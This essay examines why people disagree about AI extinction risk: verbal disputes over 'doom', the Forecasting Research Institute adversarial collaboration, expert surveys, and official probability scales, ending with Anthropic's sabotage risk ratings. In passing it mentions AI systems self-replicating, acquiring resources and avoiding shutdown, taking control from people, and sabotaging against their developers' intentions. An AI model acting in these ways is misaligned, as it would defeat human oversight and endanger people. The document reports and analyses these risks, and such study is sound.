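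The words in brackets change any probability attached to the phrase. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might give the whole phrase 60%, and a journalist who left them out would then report a 60% chance of extinction. Marks still had a reason to include them, since "extinction" alone would exclude futures that many researchers fear just as much.

Benthall tried to pin the claim down with a formula that people use for risks in general:

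R = H × E × V.

R is the risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the exposure (the value of whatever is in danger), and V is the vulnerability (the share of that value the hazard would destroy). If a house worth £300,000 has a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would destroy a third of its value, the risk is 0.01 × £300,000 × 1/3 = £1,000 a year.

For human extinction, Benthall takes the exposure to be every human life from the disaster until the sun burns out. The exposure may be different for "similarly bad outcomes". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall notes that Hinton was describing an AI that dominates people, and that such an AI puts something different at risk than one that helps people kill one another. Billions of chickens are alive but have no say over their future,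 so Hinton's image fits disempowerment better than extinction.

Benthall finds the hazard just as unclear. In one popular scenario, AI makes it cheap to design a deadly virus. Benthall argues that the virus is the direct hazard and that, if such a virus is possible, somebody might eventually design it without AI. Benthall supports AI regulation, but thinks people who take this danger seriously should also call for stronger public health institutions and better enforcement against anyone who makes such viruses.

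Part of this disagreement is about what to call the cause, since a death from an AI-designed virus could reasonably be counted under either AI or pandemics. The rest is about facts. If AI makes the virus arrive a year sooner, the world loses little time to prepare, but if the virus arrives 50 years sooner, AI is a large part of the danger. Public health measures would also do less against an AI system that was itself trying to dominate people than against a virus.

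Some replies tried to replace the word "AI" with something more exact. Benthall quotes the writer Cal Newport, who thought the main problem was "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents", which roughly means systems built on language models that people give powerful tools and leave to work alone for long periods. Benthall considered this an improvement but asked how long the horizon and how dangerous the equipment would have to be. Both terms are vague, and a speaker could make them more precise by choosing a limit for each.

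When the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the discussion in October, he avoided Benthall's question about outcomes by defining "x-risk" at the start as extinction from AI alone. He also warned readers that he used "the probability of x-risk" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes extinction, although the phrase literally means the probability that there is a risk.

Gowers's definition leaves out permanent disempowerment, which is a drawback for readers who fear that outcome. It also doesn't set a deadline, but he gives one when he asks how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and did little to reduce it.

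Defining the term did not settle how worried Gowers should be, because his doubts had been about AI itself. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026 he thought his old arguments were the kind that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes, but he was still far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

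## How much of the disagreement is about words

A shared definition would end most arguments about AI and extinction if they came only from misunderstood words. Timothy Gowers defined "x-risk" and was still unsure how worried to be, but he is only one person. A better test is to give people who disagree the same definition and see how far apart their estimates remain.

### Banning the word

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears once both sides say what they mean by a word. The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) borrows an example from William James in *Verbal Disputes*. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel,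 then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

Chalmers's method for finding verbal disputes is to ban the contested word and ask both sides to restate their disagreement without it. If they can't find a sentence they still disagree about, the dispute was verbal. Any sentence they do find is at least part of what they really disagree about. If it contains another suspicious word, they repeat the process.

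Suppose Ines says that AI is an existential threat and Karl says that it isn't. A moderator bans the words "existential" and "threat", along with substitutes such as "doom", and asks for probabilities. Both give a 2% chance that AI will kill every human by 2100. But Ines gives a 25% chance that AI will take permanent control by then while people survive, and Karl gives 5%.

The moderator now suspects that Ines and Karl use "control" differently and bans that word too. Without it, they find that Ines was including a future in which people could switch AI systems off but never do, and Karl wasn't.

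| Probability of each outcome by 2100 | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills every human being | 2% | 2% |
| People survive, but AI systems that nobody can switch off run the world for good | 10% | 5% |
| People could switch the AI systems off, but leave every important decision to them for good | 15% | 15% |

Most of the argument was verbal. What remains is a disagreement between 10% and 5% about one outcome, which evidence might narrow.

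Another pair could argue over the same sentence without any of their disagreement being verbal. Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the people in it already agree about, as well as on the sentence. So nobody can say in general whether "Is AI an existential threat?" is a question about words.

The method may also miss some merely verbal disputes. In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, Vermeulen (2018) argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, don't cover every kind.

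Some arguments about words are worth having. Chalmers gives the examples of "murder", whose meaning can decide a court case, and "torture", which affects how people feel about an act. "Existential threat" can have similar effects. Ines and Karl could agree on every number in the table and still argue about the label, because a government that calls AI an existential threat will probably spend more on preventing disaster. Their argument would then be about what the government should do.

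### The same definition, a gap of more than a hundredfold

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected all of them to put the chance above 10%.

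Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant here either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The project lasted eight weeks. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

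| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Even the most worried sceptic gave a lower final estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, soon after the release of GPT-4. Only one change had much to do with the definition. That participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which need not involve extinction or collapse.

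Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Similar stalemates occur in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said anybody's beliefs had shifted, while 24% said nobody's had and 41% said it was complicated.

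### What the two groups disagreed about

The groups started from different ideas of what normally happens. Many sceptics thought a long series of things would have to go wrong before AI could kill everyone, while many concerned participants thought a long series would have to go right for people to survive. A sceptic who lists four steps to extinction and gives each a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, chance of extinction. A concerned person who lists three conditions for survival and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have been met, gets about a 51% chance of survival and a 49% chance of extinction.

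Both calculations are correct, and "extinction" means the same thing in each. The two people disagree about what will happen if none of the events they list occurs. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will destroy a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that people will survive alongside something more intelligent than they are.

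They also trusted different evidence. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI systems actually behaving dangerously. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best they identified was that METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

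### A different deadline and a wider set of outcomes

The groups looked much more alike when the researchers asked about a longer period and less extreme outcomes. The wider set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. These are the median forecasts, with the existential catastrophe figures from the end of the project:

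| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Sceptics | Concerned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 |
| Any of the wider set | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 |
| Any of the wider set | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 |

Widening the set of outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cut the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than 5. But the difference grew from 20 to 27 percentage points, so whether the groups moved closer depends on how one measures the gap. Extending the deadline by more than 900 years then reduced the ratio to 1.3 and the difference to 10 points.

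The extra centuries mattered because the sceptics expected trouble later. Their median forecasts for the wider set were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's were 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods. The sceptics' figures add up to nearly 40%, rather than their median of 30% for the whole period, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the overall median. Both groups thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

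When asked "Could AI be a disaster for humanity?" with no deadline, members of both groups can truthfully say there is a substantial chance, but they disagree enormously about the chance of extinction this century. A debate that moves between the two questions will make the sides seem to agree at one moment and contradict each other the next.

The label "sceptic" obscures how seriously some people take a small risk. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. A newspaper could fairly quote either of them as someone worried about AI.

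But the 30% and the 40% may also exaggerate how much the groups agree, because each total combines several outcomes. For 2100, the concerned group's median forecasts for three routes to extinction (deliberate action by AI, accidents and human misuse) add up to 15.5%, and the sceptics' add up to 0.06%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to people misusing AI in a way that makes life much worse, compared with the concerned group's 2%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports the sceptics' 30% as the chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean mass death would misunderstand the sceptics' forecast.

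Similar long-range forecasts can also come from shared ignorance. Nobody knows much about the year 3000, and people who know little about a question often give middling probabilities. The ratio between the forecasts also had to shrink, because when the lower one is 30%, the higher one can be at most about 3.3 times as large.

### What 22 people can't show

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap of more than a hundredfold doesn't measure how far apart AI experts usually are. The organisers also wanted people who would collaborate well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. In a group of 11, the median is one person's answer, and choosing different participants could have changed it a lot.

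The project also had no comparison group. To measure how much a shared definition helps, researchers would need to give some pairs the definition, leave others to argue about "doom", and compare the gaps between their forecasts. Without that comparison, the results show only that a definition wasn't enough to get these 22 people to agree. The definition may still have removed some confusion before the first forecasts.

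The definition left out most forms of disempowerment, because people can lose control of their future without the economy or the population collapsing. One reader of the results estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. If the concerned participants thought the same, their estimates would have been much higher under a broader definition. The sceptics' estimates might have risen too, so the effect on the gap between the two groups is unknown.

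Even so, the collaboration is fairly strong evidence that arguments about extinction this century are not mainly about words. The participants had a precisely defined outcome, a deadline and weeks to clear up misunderstandings, and they still disagreed. Words probably cause more of the confusion in public debates, where people rarely have any of these advantages.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

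People can also disagree because one side doesn't know the other's ideas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

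Experts who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But some of the links were weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

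Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI could also be more likely to read about it. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and presumably chose it partly because they were worried. Including them would produce some correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about AI, even if learning the terms had never changed anyone's mind.

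Two other results count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. Field had each participant read one of four short passages and found no clear effect on their views. Three of the passages were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent far longer on the arguments and remained unconvinced.

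People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents didn't know "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. A debater who assumes that people unfamiliar with the term reject the idea would misjudge many of these respondents.

The survey also shows how little "concerned" can mean. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that others exaggerate it. But a campaigner could cite the 77% to show that experts are worried, while an opponent could cite many of the same people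 to show that the worry is overblown.

Field's sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 10% of those who received the survey by email answered it, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

### Motte-and-bailey arguments

Some people suspect that the other side uses ambiguous words on purpose. In a motte-and-bailey argument, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and then carries on as if they had defended the bold one. The definition of a word shifts within one argument, always in the speaker's favour. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the tactic after a kind of medieval castle, where people lived in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and withdrew to a fortified mound (the motte) during an attack.

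People accuse both sides of defending a modest claim while letting listeners infer a stronger one. In the web forum dispute about whether disempowerment is doom, one participant wrote about what people who give probabilities of doom might really believe "behind the motte-veil". The participant suspected that someone could defend the claim that AI probably won't kill everyone and let listeners conclude that humanity's future is safe.

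Another participant made a similar complaint about worried speakers, without using the term. If somebody calls a war "existential" for a country but means only that it would limit the country's growth, people see "a dishonest rhetorical sleight of hand". By the same reasoning, a speaker who warns of an existential catastrophe could frighten an audience with the thought of everyone dying but, when challenged, defend only the claim that humanity may never reach its full potential.

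Neither pattern proves dishonesty. Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk has been in print since 2002, and someone who uses it consistently isn't retreating when they explain it. A person who gives a low p(doom) may take "doom" to mean extinction. What the speaker does after the clarification helps distinguish a motte-and-bailey argument from honest confusion.

Suppose Leo says that AI is going to wipe us out, so saving for a pension is pointless. When an interviewer objects, Leo says he only means that nobody can rule it out. If his wording was careless, he should now drop the advice about pensions, which doesn't follow from a risk that might be one in a million. If he repeats the advice later, he is still relying on the claim he gave up.

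A sceptic can do the same thing. Dana says that extinction from AI is science fiction, so governments don't need rules for future systems. When challenged, she says she only means that today's chatbots can't kill everyone. That claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support her conclusion about future systems. If she keeps using it to argue against rules for those systems, she is relying on her original claim again.

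Leo and Dana may both believe they are being consistent. Their arguments fail either way, so a listener can point out the inconsistency without guessing at motives. Banning the contested phrase exposes it quickly. Without "science fiction", Dana has to say whether she means today's chatbots or anything people might build later.

Retreating to a more modest claim can also be harmless if that claim still supports the conclusion. Someone who says that AI will probably kill everyone, and then admits to meaning a 2% chance, has overstated the risk. But if they only want companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, a 2% chance may justify that just as well.

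Critics sometimes see a motte-and-bailey argument because they combine claims from different people. One researcher says that extinction is nearly certain, another says that there is a small chance of it, and a critic accuses "the doomers" of switching between the two claims. Unless one person made both claims, or used the second to defend the first, the accusation is wrong, because the two researchers disagree with each other.

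## Standard probability scales in intelligence and climate reports

An organisation that publishes many forecasts can define "likely" in advance, so that readers don't have to ask each author what it means. CIA officials tried this in the 1950s. American and British intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now have official scales. Experiments show that readers often don't follow these scales, and even readers who do will learn little from them about a risk below 5%.

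### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

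Kent then asked the other board members for their odds, which ranged from 20% to 80%. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes this as perhaps more disturbing than the State Department's mistake. The members had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely an attack was. The board had approved 28 earlier estimates, and Kent wondered how many of those hid the same kind of disagreement.

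With a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, Kent set out to match words to numbers. They began with 11 phrases and gave each one its own odds, but soon decided that the evidence in intelligence work couldn't support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands:

| Phrase | Central probability | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
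| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent wanted readers to notice what the lower phrases left open. If an estimate said that Fidel Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane, it meant there was about a 25% chance that he would. (The table puts "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", at 30%, so Kent wasn't consistent to within five points either.)

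Kent reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and insisted that writers never modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct". Officials who read a bare "possible" would know to make contingency plans. Under this rule, somebody who thinks that no one can estimate the probability of extinction from AI could call it "possible" and stop there. But the rule works only if the audience knows it. Otherwise, some people will take "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others about 50%.

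Kent also noticed that calling something important "improbable" when it has a 30% chance of happening gives a more negative impression than the writer probably intends. Psychologists later studied this problem as the direction of a phrase. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words.

### Poets and mathematicians

Kent's table did not become official policy at the time. Some officials pasted it on their office walls, but others laughed at it, and Kent resorted to pestering colleagues one by one.

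Kent disparagingly called the firmest opponents "poets". One of them argued that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too, so a writer who chooses each word carefully may still fail to get the meaning across. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it.

In reply, Kent accused the poets of fudging. A writer who lacks the evidence for "probably" can write "distinctly possible", which suggests fairly high odds without committing the writer to any. The writer will seem to have predicted the event if it happens, but can deny having done so if it doesn't. Saying "AI could well destroy us" protects a speaker in the same way.

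People on Kent's own side also disagreed about what the words meant. Analysts who studied aerial photographs had carefully defined their terms, but their "possible" was roughly Kent's "probable", and their "probable" was roughly his "almost certain". An official who read both kinds of report would have had to interpret the same word differently in each.

Even a strict scale leaves some sentences unclear. "We believe it is likely" contains two expressions that Kent put at 75%. Multiplying them gives 56%, which is surely not what the writer means. Kent solved this by treating only "likely" as a statement of the odds and "we believe" as an expression of modesty.

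### A survey of analysts and policy officers

Another CIA article of the time tested whether the people who wrote intelligence reports and the people who read them understood the same words alike. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each expression, they marked a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, or said that no number applied. These are some of the results:

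| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% | 79% |

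Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within ten points of the most common answer. Only 16 of the 41 expressions passed. "Serious possibility" failed in both groups, with most answers spread between 25% and 95%.

Policy officers' most common answers were five or ten points lower than analysts' for several strong expressions, the same for many others, and higher for "serious possibility". These figures only partly support Wark's statement that policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities. Still, analysts write the reports and policy officers act on them, so a ten-point gap on "highly likely" would lead policy officers to read some warnings as weaker than the analysts intended.

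The 50% for "possibly" is misleading. If someone marked several numbers, Wark recorded their average, so a person who shared Kent's view that "possible" covers everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%. The most common answer for "some slight chance" was 10%, but the form had no option between 0% and 10%, so people who took the phrase to mean 1% could not say so.

Only one of the 303 people rejected numbers for every expression. Wark took this as a sign that most of the intelligence community accepted the use of numbers, although people who disliked it may have thrown the form away.

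### The scales now in force

Governments and scientists have since adopted standard scales for probability words, which Kent could not establish. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the probability terms for American intelligence analysts, and British analysts use a "probability yardstick". The IPCC has its own scale for the scientists who write its climate reports.

| US Directive 203 | UK probability yardstick | IPCC |
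|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
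| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

"Likely" has a different range in each column. Intelligence analysts in Washington and London can call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but climate scientists can't. At 85%, climate scientists can still use "likely", while the analysts need a stronger term.

The differences can be larger for other words. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and "a realistic possibility" in a British one. If both governments gave an event involving AI that same chance, newspapers could report that British intelligence was more worried than American intelligence.

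The scales also differ in design. The American bands touch, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a term. The British bands have gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to decide whether it is closer to "highly unlikely" or "unlikely". The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", although a careful author would choose the narrower term. The IPCC also has a few extra terms, including "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

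These definitions are all valid, but readers need to know which organisation wrote a sentence to tell which one applies. Someone who learned from climate reports that "very unlikely" means less than 10% could underestimate the probability in an American intelligence judgement, where the phrase can mean almost 20%.

### Likelihood and confidence

A probability word on one of these scales describes how likely an event is, and agencies use separate terms to describe the evidence. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a probability word and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. IPCC reports base confidence on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees, and they add a likelihood where one can be estimated.

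Officials need to know both the probability of an event and how much confidence the evidence supports, because the confidence level helps them decide whether to act now or investigate first. Suppose a minister hears that there is a 10% chance that a foreign AI company will lose control of one of its systems this year. If the estimate comes from the company's own safety tests, the minister may as well act on it now. If it comes from rumours, a month of further investigation could move the estimate to 1% or 40%, and might save the government from an expensive mistake.

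Readers confuse confidence with probability. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel tested this in two experiments published in 2023, one of which included 41 intelligence analysts. A lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities a reader considers and leave the middle of the range roughly where it was. In the experiments, the confidence level shifted people's estimates up or down more than it changed the width of the range. Both analysts and non-experts made this mistake.

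If a speaker says that AI has "a 10% chance of causing extinction, but I have low confidence in that", listeners may come away with a figure below 10%. Low confidence is not a reason to lower the estimate. If anything, an estimate of 10% has more room to be too low than too high, since the true figure could be at most ten points lower but up to 90 points higher.

The experiments also raise doubts about how firmly people hold the meanings of these words. Irwin and Mandel asked analysts and non-experts for a best estimate of the probability that "likely" and "unlikely" each meant, and for the lowest and highest probabilities each could mean, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent numbers.

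### Whether readers follow the scales

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale in 2009 by giving people sentences from the 2007 IPCC report and asking what probability its writers meant. The answers often differed from the official definitions, even when people had them available.

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a much larger study, with 25 groups of participants in 24 countries. Readers generally took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, which made strong scientific conclusions sound less certain and remote dangers sound more likely. The IPCC defines "very likely" as 90% or more and "very unlikely" as 10% or less, but readers generally put the first below 90% and the second above 10%.

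When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people's answers moved closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished better between the terms. This worked across the countries studied, which matters for the IPCC because its reports reach readers in many languages.

Wintle and colleagues, whose 2019 study supplied some of the general readings of "possible", ran a similar test of the American intelligence scale with 924 people. Some saw the probability range in brackets after each term. Others could click to open the full table, or move the mouse over the word to see its range. A control group saw no definitions.

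Only putting the probability range in brackets within the sentence made a substantial difference. On average, 66% of answers then matched the official meaning, compared with 32% in the control group. The table and the pop-up gave the same information, but readers had to look for it, and people who already think they know what "likely" means have little reason to look. A glossary at the back of a report on AI risk would probably fail for the same reason.

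Even when people could see the numbers, about a third of their answers did not match the scale. Some may have disagreed with the forecast and given their own estimate of how likely the event was instead of the author's.

In a 2021 experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin compared three ways of expressing probability: words alone, numbers alone, and words with numbers. Numbers communicated the intended probability better than words alone, and adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit. Mandel and Irwin concluded that agencies should replace defined probability words with numbers.

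The result is about accuracy, and a writer may have other reasons to keep the word. Some readers find a sentence without percentages easier to follow. In Irwin and Mandel's later experiments, the intelligence analysts were split about evenly over which format they preferred, although most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

### What rounding costs

Agencies also defend using words instead of numbers by arguing that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 75% chance in world politics. If that is true, a broad term like "likely" loses no information, and a precise figure implies knowledge that forecasters don't have. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this argument in 2018 with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each forecast, as if the forecaster could use only a few standard terms, and checked whether this made the forecasts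 less accurate.

Squared error is a common measure of forecast accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives half of a large set of events a 57.5% chance and the other half a 77.5% chance, and the events in each half happen at those rates. The average score is about 0.209. Both numbers fall in the American band for "likely", whose midpoint is 67.5%. Replacing every forecast with that midpoint raises the average score by 0.01, which makes the forecasts almost 5% less accurate by this measure.

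That loss appears only if the original differences reflected real knowledge. If the forecaster had been choosing between 57.5% and 77.5% at random, rounding would have improved the score. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made real forecasts worse, including when they rounded to the bands that American intelligence analysts use, and that the best forecasters lost the most. The result didn't depend on forecasts very close to 0% or 100%, or on questions about the near future.

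This is strong evidence that people can make finer distinctions than the official terms allow, at least about questions such as whether a government will fall within a year. It doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a 0.1% chance of human extinction from a 2.5% chance. The tournament had no comparable events, and the difference would barely affect the usual score anyway. If the correct probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 2.5% raises the expected squared error by less than 0.0006, but in a world of eight billion people it raises the estimate of expected deaths from 8 million to 200 million.

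### Everything below 5%

Intelligence analysts designed their scales mainly for events that might well happen, such as a coup or an election defeat. Many estimates of extinction from AI fall at or below the bottom of the scale. The forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up, all for extinction from AI by 2100, show what happens to them:

| Median estimate | UK term | US term | Narrowest IPCC term |
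|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | Remote chance | Almost no chance | Extremely unlikely |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | Remote chance | None | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates shown examples of rare events) | Remote chance | None | Exceptionally unlikely |

The highest of these estimates is 900,000 times the lowest, yet a British analyst would call all three a "remote chance." That term covers both a 4% risk of extinction, which means 320 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk, which means 8,000. The American scale strictly has no term for anything below 1%, so an American analyst would presumably stretch "almost no chance" to cover it.

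A scale like this can also make a large disagreement look small. In the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the median final estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. On the British yardstick those are "a remote chance" and "highly unlikely", which are adjacent terms. A reader who saw only the words might think that eight weeks of argument had brought the two sides close to agreement.

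Readers who don't know the scale will probably also choose too high a number. People typically read "remote" as about 7%, and many would have no reason to suspect that the writer meant one in a million.

A scale for small risks needs narrower bands near zero. The UK's National Risk Register, which compares emergencies such as pandemics and floods, uses roughly this kind of scale. Its 2023 edition has five likelihood levels, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would fall into different levels, although all risks below 0.2% would still share one. The register covers only the next few years and was not designed for forecasts to 2100.

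Another option is to round estimates to the nearest power of ten, such as "about 1 in 100" or "about 1 in 1,000". This would keep the most important disagreements visible without suggesting that a forecaster can tell 0.38% from 0.45%, which is hard to believe when the question's format can change an estimate so much.

### Probability words in official reports on AI

British assessments of AI and cyberattacks already use the yardstick. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. But the forecast doesn't specify how large the increase would be. Either a 1% or a tenfold increase in attacks would make it true, so the high probability doesn't show that the centre expected a disaster.

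The same assessment said there was "a realistic possibility" that some highly capable states had enough malware to train an AI model to write more. On the yardstick, this means a 40–50% chance. Readers without the yardstick might interpret the phrase in many different ways, as Kent's board did with a similar one.

In May 2025 the centre judged that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely" before 2027, which on the yardstick means a 25–35% chance. A company that took "unlikely" to mean it needn't prepare would have ignored a risk of at least one in four.

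The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers risks closer to extinction, including loss of control. It has less evidence to draw on than IPCC reports, which can use long records and tested climate models. The 2026 edition describes expert opinion on loss of control as divided instead of choosing a probability word. The 2025 edition said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity deserved attention.

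This reports the disagreement fairly and avoids the false consensus of 1951. But the three descriptions also rely on probability words that nobody has defined. An expert who puts loss of control at 5% could fit the first group or the third, depending on how they read "implausible" and "modest". A government can't tell from the words whether the typical expert in the third group would say 2% or 20%.

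### What Anthropic means by "low"

AI companies have begun to rate the risks of their own models in words that none of the official scales defines. The clearest example is Anthropic, which has published several ratings of the risk that its models will lead to catastrophe by acting against people's intentions.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered models up to mid-July, including one that only Anthropic staff could use.

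| Published | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

The first three ratings are all "very low" and differ only in their qualifications. "Not negligible" gives as little idea of the size of the risk as "non-zero" does. "Higher than for previous models" gives a direction, but the risk could have risen by a tenth or by a factor of ten and still be "very low".

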